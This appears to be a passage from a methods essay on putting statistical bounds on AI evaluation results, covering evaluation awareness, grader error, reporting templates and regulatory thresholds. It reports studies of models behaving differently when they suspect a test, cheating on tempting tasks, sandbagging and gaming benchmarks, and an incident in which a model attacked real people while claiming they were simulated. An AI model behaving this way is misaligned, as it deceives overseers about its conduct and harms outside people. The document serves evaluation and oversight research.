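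Newer models don't always voice awareness of being tested more often than older ones. Apollo Research found voiced awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. But a model can stop mentioning tests and still act on its suspicion. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The difference in type-hint use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in a smaller one.

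### Whether suspicion changes behavior

A model's frequent awareness that it is being tested isn't enough to show that it behaved differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so, and acting on it. To learn whether a model acts on its suspicion, researchers have to change the suspicion and check whether the behavior changes too.

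*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models putting on good behavior for a test would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose worsened them.

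A model's reasoning about what is being tested matters elsewhere too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety benchmark 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its limits. A single figure for awareness combines these cases.

The size of the effect varies across other experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which voiced awareness had little causal effect on open-weight models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Successive versions of one model can also differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling the models that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.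 Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Its stated belief in a simulation may therefore have been as much an excuse for the attacks as a cause of them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's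 reasoning mentions a simulation.

For most published results, nobody has measured how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. According to cheema, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives neither the direction nor the size of this effect. AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by two earlier Claude models, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they were aware of the test.

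### The worst case

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle this kind of missing information. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) credits his "assumption-free" bounds of 1990 as the start of partial identification, the study of what data can establish when they can't determine a single value. The bounds come from keeping what the data establish and letting the unknown part take every possible value.

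Suppose the model suspects a test in a share a of the lab's runs, and misbehaves at a rate m in the others. The lab wants to know the rate in the same scenarios if the model had never suspected anything. Let x be the unknown rate at which the suspicious runs would then have gone wrong. The target is a weighted average:

rate without suspicion = (1 − a)m + ax

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1,

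(1 − a)m ≤ rate without suspicion ≤ (1 − a)m + a

The calculation for the untested payroll tasks was the same, with a = 0.1. The width of the interval is always a, as the table shows for m = 2%.

| Share of suspicious runs (a) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 2.98% |
| 16% | 1.68% | 17.68% |
| 43% | 1.14% | 44.14% |
| 96% | 0.08% | 96.08% |

At a = 0.96, the interval is nearly uninformative. It excludes only rates below 0.08% and above 96.08%, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't help. Sampling error widens it slightly. If the model suspected a test in 480 of the lab's 500 runs, only 20 runs remain to estimate m. If all 20 are clean, the 95% upper bound on m is 13.9%, and the upper bound on the target is 96.6%.

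When misbehavior is rare, it matters if a model voices awareness of being tested in even a tiny share of runs. In simulated deployment, GPT-5.2 did so in at most about 47 per 100,000 conversations (2.6 × 0.018%). In the worst case, all of those conversations would count as misbehavior, adding 47 per 100,000 to the upper bound. The measured rate of misbehavior was lower than that in seven of the nine categories of forbidden content that Williams and colleagues list.

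Assumption-free bounds are just as wide for AI graders. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if graders' errors can depend on each other in any way, a panel's grades are consistent with any true rate from 0 to 100%. Outside calibration narrows this range.

### Assuming a limit on the effect

Manski's bounds ignore how the model behaved in the suspicious runs. To use that evidence, the lab has to assume something about how far suspicion can change behavior. One option is to assume that it lowers misbehavior at most k-fold. If the suspicious runs misbehave at a rate s, they would have misbehaved at a rate of at most ks without suspicion, so

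upper bound = (1 − a)m + a × min(1, ks)

With a = 0.96, m = 2%, s = 1% and k = 5, the upper bound falls from 96.08% to 4.88%. The lower bound stays at 0.08%. It would rise to 1.04% if the lab also assumed that suspicion never makes misbehavior more likely, but the Mythos 5 incident is a reason to doubt that assumption.

When every run is clean, m and s are both zero in the sample, and the formula gives an upper bound of zero because it leaves out sampling error. The lab can fix this by multiplying its 0.60% bound by k, because the formula never gives more than k times the overall misbehavior rate in the test. The lab doesn't need to know in which runs the model was suspicious, which helps because suspicion doesn't always appear in a model's output.

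| Assumed k | Upper bound after 500 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1 (suspicion never lowers misbehavior) | 0.60% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 60% |

The 95% confidence level applies only to the 0.60%. The value of k is an assumption that more clean runs can't test, but experiments with and without cues that the model is being tested can help estimate it. The cheating rates from peralice give a k of 34/7, or about 4.9, for Fable 5.2, and 57/53, or about 1.1, for Fable 5.1. A lab that measured k on Fable 5.1 and reused it for Fable 5.2 would have set its upper bound more than four times too low.

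Even 4.9 may be an underestimate, because Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line, which would have lowered the 34%. A ratio measured on frequent cheating also may not apply to something as rare as deleting records. If a model misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it, no finite k is large enough, so clean runs in which it suspects a test are no evidence that it is safe.

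Researchers have used the same kind of assumption for changes in tasks. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) predicted how well language models would do on altered versions of math problems. A standard correction for visible differences between the old and new problems gave overly optimistic predictions, especially when the new problems required different logic. A worst-case bound reached the true score only when the researchers assumed strong enough hidden differences. They suggest using benchmarks to choose a plausible strength for these differences.

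If the lab can't justify a single value of k, it can report the largest value at which its claim still holds. For the claim that the model deletes records in fewer than 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, that value is about 8.

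## Putting the parts together in a published report

Suppose the lab repeats its office test on a larger scale. Its staff write 3,000 new scenarios, the model runs once in each, and the grader flags no deleted records. In 600 of the runs, the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. The lab wants an upper bound on how often the model would delete records in scenarios like these if it never suspected a test.

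### A worked example

| Step | Upper bound | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 3,000 clean runs | 0.10% | Sampling statistics, 95% confidence |
| Count only the 2,400 runs without voiced suspicion | 0.125% | Sampling statistics, 95% confidence |
| Allow for a grader that catches 80% of deletions | 0.156% | Calibration on labeled runs |
| Put the other 600 back, with no assumption about them | 20.1% | Worst case |
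| Or put them back, assuming a rate at most ten times that of the 2,400 | 0.44% | Judgment |

The 0.156% covers only the kind of scenario that didn't make the model suspicious, which is four fifths of the total. To cover the rest, the lab uses the weighted average from the previous section, where x is the rate the 600 suspicious runs would have had without suspicion:

overall rate ≤ 0.8 × 0.156% + 0.2 × x

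With no assumption, x could be 100%, and the bound is 20.1%. If x is at most ten times the rate in the other runs, it can't exceed 1.56%, and the bound is 0.44%.

Leaving out the suspicious runs raises the bound by a quarter, and so does correcting for the grader. Putting the suspicious runs back with no assumption multiplies it by almost 130. Ten times as many runs, with the same share of suspicion, would only bring the 20.1% down to 20.0%. Halving the share of suspicious runs would bring it down to 10.1%, so the lab should spend its money on more realistic scenarios before it pays for more runs. (The 600 is also a sample, and allowing for that would add about a point to the 20.1%.)

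The tenfold assumption makes extra runs useful again, because the bound then shrinks in proportion to the sampling error. But the bound depends heavily on the assumed factor, and would be 3.2% with a factor of 100 instead of ten.

"Tenfold" is also ambiguous, so a lab that writes only "assuming at most a tenfold effect" leaves readers to guess which of two bounds it means. The 0.44% bound assumes that the 600 scenarios where the model voiced suspicion would, without that suspicion, go wrong at most ten times as often as the other 2,400. The factor k in the previous section instead compared the same scenarios with and without suspicion. If the lab assumes that suspicion lowers misbehavior at most tenfold in that sense, the bound is ten times the figure for all 3,000 runs after the grader correction, or 1.25%. This is almost three times as high, mainly because 600 clean runs can't rule out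 a 0.5% rate of misbehavior under suspicion. However, the 1.25% bound holds even if the model often suspected a test without mentioning it, while the 0.44% bound doesn't, since silent suspicion could have kept some of the 2,400 runs clean.

Listing the steps separately lets a reader reject one and keep the others. Suppose the lab estimated its 80% sensitivity from a grader that caught 16 of 20 known deletions. As in the earlier example, the true sensitivity could be as low as 56%, which raises the third bound to 0.27% and the last one to 0.76%. A reader can make that correction in a minute with the table, but can't make it from the 0.44% alone.

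### A template for two kinds of result

The table fills in a short template for the lab's hacking test and its new office test. The hacking bounds come from the earlier calculation, in which the lab finished testing on January 1.

| | Capability result | Misbehavior result |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of hacking tasks like the lab's 40 that a well-equipped attacker could get this model to solve | Share of runs in which this model deletes records, in office scenarios like the lab's 3,000, when it suspects no test |
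| Counts | 12 of 40 solved, one attempt each | 0 of 3,000 flagged, 600 with voiced suspicion, none excluded |
| Elicitation effort | One scaffold at a stated token budget, no fine-tuning | Every scenario gave the model a motive and the access to delete records; it can delete them when told to |
| Lower bound and its ground | 16.6%, from sampling statistics | 0%, since no run failed |
| Upper bound and its ground | 46.5% with the lab's tools, from sampling statistics; 63.5% with today's best elicitation, from one measured gap on an older model | 0.156% for scenarios that raise no suspicion, from sampling and calibration; 0.44% for all scenarios, from judgment; 20.1% without that judgment |
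| Assumptions | No sandbagging; better elicitation at most doubles the odds of success; new methods multiply them by 1.5 every six months | Independent runs; a grader that catches 80%; no silent suspicion; the 600 scenarios at most ten times as risky as the rest |
| Expiry date | Early September, when the upper bound reaches the 75% threshold | Any change to the model's weights, instructions or tools, and six months at the latest |

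The target quantity has to include the test conditions, because they can matter more than the model. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on tasks such as filling in tax and medical records from given facts. On average, the models distorted the record in 1.2% of runs, but in 24.8% when the prompt hinted at an internal reporting rule that conflicted with the facts.

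Qi and colleagues conclude that a misbehavior rate should be reported with the condition it was measured under and a capability reference, which is evidence that the model could have done the task properly. Without that evidence, a reader can't tell whether the model broke rules it could have followed or was unable to follow them. For a clean result, the lab also needs evidence that the model could have misbehaved. If the model doesn't know how to delete a file, 3,000 clean runs don't show whether it would delete one if it could, so the template states that the model can delete files.

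A report also needs to state whether a higher or lower value of each rate is better. In the same experiments, telling models they were being evaluated tended to lower all three measured outcomes, though weakly. Two were rates of misbehavior, so lower was better. The third was accuracy on hazardous questions, where a drop relative to harmless questions is the sandbagging the test was meant to detect.

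### What readers can do with counts

Anyone can compute sampling bounds for a published result that includes its counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the counts for the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a hacking challenge. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), which gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 10% to 36%. The interval applies to further runs of that challenge in the same setup, with internet access on and the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models off. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, so the interval is weak evidence of how the model would behave in AISI's current tests.

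Percentages are harder to use when a report omits the number of scenarios. Suppose a developer reports only that its new model broke the rules of a test in 3% of scenarios, compared with 4% for its current model and 40% for an older one. Even with just 100 scenarios per model, the intervals would be 0.6% to 8.5% for the new model and 30% to 50% for the older one, which would be good evidence of an improvement. But reliably telling 3% from 4% would take roughly 5,000 independent scenarios per model, so without the counts nobody can conclude that the new model behaves better than the current one.

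Reporting counts also makes missing data easier to see. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. In a small survey, one answer can noticeably change the bound. Suppose 19 of 20 staff answer "no" and one leaves the question blank. Counting the blank as a "no" gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the share of "yes" answers among such staff, while counting it as a "yes" gives 21.6%. METR also criticized the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options.

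Qi and colleagues handle missing data better. They planned 39,165 runs, analyzed 39,077 and list the rest. In the tests that tempted models to use a risky tool, 58 of 5,985 planned runs are missing, so even if the models had misbehaved in all of them, the overall rate would rise by at most one percentage point. However, the 7,950 runs on distorted records come from only five scenarios, so they can't support a narrow interval for record-keeping in general, for the reasons given earlier about repeated runs.

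### Likelihoods in words

There is often no count to publish for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July 15, instead argues through a chain of claims and states their likelihoods in words. Claim 1 is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. Claim 3 is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe if it did exist.

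The report separates its claims, gives reasons for each, and lists its limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. This structure is closer to the template than a table of scores would be.

Verbal ratings are hard to combine, however. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. Suppose a reader takes Claim 6 to mean a 60% chance of prevention. The chance of hidden misalignment that nobody stops is then 4% if "very unlikely" means 10%, but 0.4% if it means 1%. Changes in a rating are also hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in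 August. Readers can't tell from these words whether the estimate went up by half or tenfold.

The chain also has a statistical weakness. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four narrower claims, two of which rate hidden misalignment as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" if they were independent, but they are not fully independent. A clean record with earlier models and a clean alignment assessment are both reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden their misbehavior, which is Claim 1. If Claim 1 is wrong, both become much weaker evidence.

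In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

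In the template, this disagreement would appear in the row that gives the basis for the upper bound, and it would change the expiry date. A bound based on good alignment training might still hold for the next model if Anthropic trains it the same way, whereas one based on the model being too weak to do much harm becomes less reliable with every release.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers saw examples that the public version left out, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone judging the bound from the public version alone would therefore have been too optimistic.

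METR had much more access for its review of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A single verdict of "low risk" would have hidden the second finding, which amounts to an upper bound above the early-warning threshold.

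### Time horizons near the top of the scale

METR's time horizons are among the best-known capability results that come with intervals. METR's original method fits a curve for each model, in which the chance p of solving a task depends on the time t that a skilled person needs for it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The horizon is the t at which p is 50%, or 2^(α/β). Because α and β are in the exponent, small errors in estimating them produce large errors in the horizon. If the estimate of α is too high by β, the horizon doubles.

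METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and warns that time horizons are not precise. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that this interval is wide because the model had nearly saturated the benchmark. When a model solves almost everything, the few tasks it fails determine where the curve crosses 50%, and a slightly different set of hard tasks could move that point a long way. The uncertainty is mostly upward, since the upper end of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate and the lower end is a bit less than half of it.

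These intervals come from resampling the tasks and results, so they don't account for errors in the human times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that for 29% of METR's 228 tasks the human time is an expert's estimate, because timed attempts were missing or unusable. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common for the long tasks, the ones that matter for the newest models.

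ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that treating the human times as uncertain widens the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would be more serious. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for that in both directions would widen the interval for Opus 4.6 from 5.3–66 hours to about 2.3–152 hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the trend changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, since an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast they improve. The same data can therefore support a fairly narrow range for the growth rate but only a wide one for any particular model's horizon.

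Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In the template's terms, the update changed the target quantity without changing its name.

Human task time is also not a uniform unit of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. They found tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They recommend publishing the curve along with the horizons.

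In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but reported that it couldn't get one without more hard tasks. It instead judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the results matched the existing trend and Anthropic had shared some supporting evidence. This is a good way to report a failed bound, since METR gave the number of tasks, said they didn't settle the question, and explained the basis for its judgment.

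METR (2026) published its later verdict on Mythos 5.2 on November 9 but labeled it as its view on September 23. It was uncertain, but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The date mattered because by November 9 METR had finished a separate assessment with much more inside information, and it told readers to use that one for the broader picture. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November survey of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

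### The false-precision objection

One could object that this makes the problem worse. The 0.44% in the worked example has two significant digits, but the factor of ten behind it is a guess, and a different expert might have said 3 or 50. Multiplying a measurement by that guess gives another guess, but the result looks like a statistic. People will quote it without the table, and they may attach "95% confidence" to it.

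The label would be wrong even if the expert were fairly sure. Suppose the expert is 90% sure that the factor is at most ten, and experts who are this sure are right 90% of the time. The sampling bound can fail 5% of the time and the judgment 10% of the time, so the combined claim could fail up to 15% of the time. The report could then claim at most 85% confidence, and even that figure assumes an expert accuracy that nobody has measured.

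A developer could also choose the factor by working backward from the bound it needs. If it needs a bound below 0.5%, any factor up to 12 will do, and its experts are unlikely to settle on a higher one.

A bare score relies on the same judgments but leaves them unstated. Someone who reads "0 of 3,000" as proof that the model deletes records less than 0.1% of the time in ordinary use has assumed a perfect grader and a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. Those are stronger assumptions than an 80% grader and a tenfold effect. Reading the result as "the model doesn't delete records" also ignores sampling error. If the report doesn't choose a factor, the reader uses a factor of one without noticing.

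I think the reply wins on whether to state the assumptions, but it doesn't justify a single combined number.

The report should give 0.156% and 0.44% side by side, with the grounds for each, and round the judged figure to "about 0.4%" so that it looks no more exact than it is. The lab can also publish the break-even factor of 12, as it could with k. Readers can then judge for themselves whether 12 is enough, which removes most of the benefit of working backward.

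Cotra says current practice is far from this. Companies don't generally make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark. The lab left this last possibility out of its list of assumptions. If the office scenarios resemble the model's training exercises, all 3,000 runs could be clean for that reason alone, and the lab would have to add a row to its table for another factor it can't yet measure.

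## How regulators can read an interval

A regulator has to compare an interval with a threshold, and the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. The lab's first hacking test gave 12 successes on 40 tasks, with a 95% interval of 16.6% to 46.5%. Suppose for now that the threshold applies to the success rate with the lab's own tools and token budget, so the interval only has to account for sampling error.

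### One interval under two rules

If the developer must show that the model is safe, it may release the model only when the upper bound is below the threshold. If the regulator must instead show that the model is dangerous, it may block the model only when the lower bound is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Where the interval lies | Developer must show safety | Regulator must show danger |
|---|---|---|---|
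| 15% | Entirely above | Blocked | Blocked |
| 40% | On both sides | Blocked | Released |
| 50% | Entirely below | Released | Released |

With a threshold of 40%, neither side can prove its case, so the same 40 tasks lead to opposite decisions depending on which side bears the burden of proof.

Each rule limits one kind of mistake. When the developer must show safety, a model whose true rate is 40% or more gets released at most 2.5% of the time. When the regulator must show danger, a model whose true rate is 40% or less gets blocked at most 2.5% of the time. With only 40 tasks, the opposite mistake is common under either rule. The first rule releases a model only if it solves at most 9 tasks, so it blocks an acceptable model with a true rate of 30% about 80% of the time. The second blocks a model only if it solves at least 23 tasks, so it releases a dangerous model with a true rate of 50%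 about 79% of the time.

When the threshold falls inside the interval, a regulator can also ask for more tests. If the model then solved 120 of 400 tasks, the interval would run from about 26% to 35%, and the model could be released under both rules. More tests don't always settle the question, though. If the true rate were 39%, the lab would need about 9,000 tasks for even a 50% chance of getting the upper bound below the 40% threshold. The regulator therefore has to say beforehand what happens if the testing budget runs out while the threshold is still inside the interval.

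### What each rule rewards

A developer that must show an upper bound below 40% benefits from careful testing, because careless testing widens the interval and so raises the upper bound. If the model scores 30%, the developer misses the requirement with a test of 10 tasks (the interval is 6.7% to 65.2%) or 40 tasks, but meets it with 400.

If the regulator decides by the lower bound, the same developer gains from testing less. For example, a model might solve 60% of such tasks in the long run, well above the threshold. A regulator who has to prove danger would block it about 17% of the time with 10 tasks, 69% of the time with 40, and almost always with 400. If the regulator decides by the point estimate, the width of the interval doesn't affect the decision, so the developer has little reason to run more tasks to narrow it.

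A lab benefits from weak elicitation under both of those rules. It also benefits under the upper-bound rule if the upper bound covers only sampling error. If the lab uses a poor scaffold and the model solves 4 of 40 tasks, the interval is 2.8% to 23.7%, and the model passes easily.

To remove that reward, regulators have to include an allowance for the elicitation gap in the upper bound, and the allowance has to be larger when the developer has done less elicitation. For example, a regulator could assume that better elicitation would triple the odds of success unless the developer has measured a smaller gap. The poor scaffold's upper bound would then be 48%, and the model would fail. A developer who thinks tripling is too pessimistic can do the elicitation work needed to show that the gap is smaller. The developer could still cheat by using weak techniques to measure the gap, so someone outside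 the company should measure it or at least check the measurement.

A developer can also avoid a bad upper bound by not testing for a harm, so the regulator has to list the harms that need a bound and treat a missing bound as a failure.

### Choosing the population or the confidence level

A developer can change the result without changing the model or falsifying anything. Suppose it runs 1,000 office scenarios in which the model has made a mistake it could hide, and the model deletes records in 20 of them. The rate is 2%, with an interval of 1.2% to 3.1%. If the developer adds 9,000 routine scenarios with nothing to hide and sees no more deletions, the rate falls to 0.2%, with an interval of 0.12% to 0.31%. If the threshold is 0.5%, the whole interval has moved from above it to below it. Each interval is correct for its own reference distribution.

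The confidence level is a similar choice. For 12 successes on 40 tasks, a one-sided upper bound at 80% confidence is about 38%, which is under the 40% threshold. A bound computed this way may be too low one time in five.

The remedy is for the regulator to specify the population of scenarios, how much each type counts, and the confidence level before anyone sees results. The regulator could also set a separate threshold for the riskiest type, so that averaging in routine scenarios can't hide its results. Developers would register each test before running it and report every result.

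If a regulator fixed the scenarios themselves, developers could train on them. A regulator can instead fix the procedure for writing scenarios and draw new ones for each model. NIST has started a similar program, which tests models on data they have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will begin with models that process images as well as text.

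### What official texts require

None of the main official texts requires a developer to report an interval.

| Text | Status | Who sets the thresholds | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Developer | Safety margin required, with no size or method |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer | No specific requirement |
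| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developer | No specific requirement, but a state office may add reporting rules |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft guidance | Not covered | Recommends intervals or standard errors |

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, goes furthest in accounting for uncertainty. Under Measure 4.1, developers define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must account for uncertainty in the assessment from sources such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". It must also allow for capability gains after the test and for users getting around safeguards.

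Those are most of the things a developer needs to report an upper bound honestly. But the chapter sets no minimum margin, and Measure 3.4 lets developers express a risk as a percentage range or just as "moderate" or "critical". Large enough samples and statistical power appear only in the glossary, as examples of how to show that a test was sound. A developer could apparently comply by reporting a point estimate, a margin and a written justification.

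Measure 4.2 puts the burden on the developer, who may proceed only after finding the risks acceptable. This burden is lighter than it looks because the developer also writes the criteria for "acceptable". Some other requirements limit this freedom. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do. If the developer can't find qualified outside evaluators, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Its report to the EU's AI Office must give the safety margins, the results of all relevant evaluations and the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

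According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply with the AI Act without following the Code, and from August 2, 2026 the Commission can request information, demand access to models or recall them.

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's main provisions, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments and the results. The section doesn't mention intervals, margins or confidence levels, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that published only "0 failures in 3,000 runs" probably wouldn't be at risk under that provision, but one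 that described the result as proof that its model never deletes records might be, if the claim concerned a catastrophic risk.

New York's law is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

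Both state laws require developers to comply with their own frameworks, but neither lets officials block a model because its upper bound is too high. If a developer's framework promises to act whenever an upper bound crosses a threshold, the developer is legally required to do so. This makes commitments based on intervals enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason not to make them. In New York, section 1429 lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements. The office could probably use this power to require counts and intervals without a new law, even from developers that haven't promised them.

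Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators in Congress were working in September on a bill that would also override state AI laws. A power to block "unsafe" models could work under either burden of proof, so the bill's effect would depend on which one its final text sets.

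The clearest official support for intervals is in voluntary guidance from NIST. The agency released AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the test covered. It also warns that these statistics may leave out variation from prompt formats and test conditions.

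Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes that warning and recommends that reports also include worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database. An interval around that average also treats the two failures as equal, so a regulator who sets a single threshold for all failures can approve a model that fails rarely but disastrously.

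### The 95/95 criterion in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have used bounds to make decisions for decades. In one standard analysis, a pipe breaks, the reactor loses cooling water and the metal tubes around the fuel heat up. US rules limit the metal to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Engineers simulate the accident many times, each time drawing uncertain inputs, such as the heat the fuel still produces, from agreed ranges.

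Under the 95/95 criterion, engineers have to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible outcomes stay below the limit. The usual method, from the statistician Samuel Wilks, requires 59 simulations with every result below the limit. The calculation is the same as for clean test runs, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Allowing one result above the limit raises the number of simulations to 93.

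The numbers don't carry over to AI. At a million runs a day, a 5% misbehavior rate would mean 50,000 cases daily. Nuclear regulators can accept 5% because it applies only after a major pipe has broken, which is very rare, and because the plant has other protections.

The criterion is workable partly because the temperature limit reflects experiments on when the metal becomes brittle. Regulators also define the accident and review the simulation software and the input ranges before relying on the answer, and the software has had to reproduce the results of physical experiments. AI evaluators have nothing comparable for most harms. OpenAI's deployment simulation is perhaps the closest equivalent, and its worst forecast was 21 times too low. No experiment has shown that a model becomes dangerous when it solves 40% or 75% of a set of hacking tasks.

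The history of the nuclear rule may be more useful to AI regulators than the 59 runs. In the 1970s, US regulators didn't trust realistic simulations, so they prescribed pessimistic assumptions. For example, engineers had to assume that the fuel gave off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. In 1988, after years of experiments, regulators began to accept realistic calculations with a stated uncertainty. The assumption that better elicitation would triple a model's odds could work the same way. It would be a crude penalty for missing measurements, and developers could replace it once they had made them.

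### Non-inferiority margins in drug trials

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an alternative by more than a margin the researchers chose before the trial. The drug passes if the unfavorable end of the confidence interval stays within that margin. It doesn't have to be better than the alternative, but it can't pass just because a small or inconclusive trial found no significant difference.

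In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance that used this approach to limit the harm from new diabetes drugs. The measure was the ratio of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with the drug to those without it. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% interval had to be below 1.8, which rules out an 80% increase. If it was above 1.3, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. For a drug that adds no risk, a trial needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to rule out 1.3.

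The diabetes drug saxagliptin passed in a trial of 16,492 patients, with a ratio of 1.00 and an interval of 0.89 to 1.12. But 27% more patients were hospitalized for heart failure (interval 7% to 51%), which wasn't part of the main measure. A model could likewise pass on every listed harm and still cause an unlisted one.

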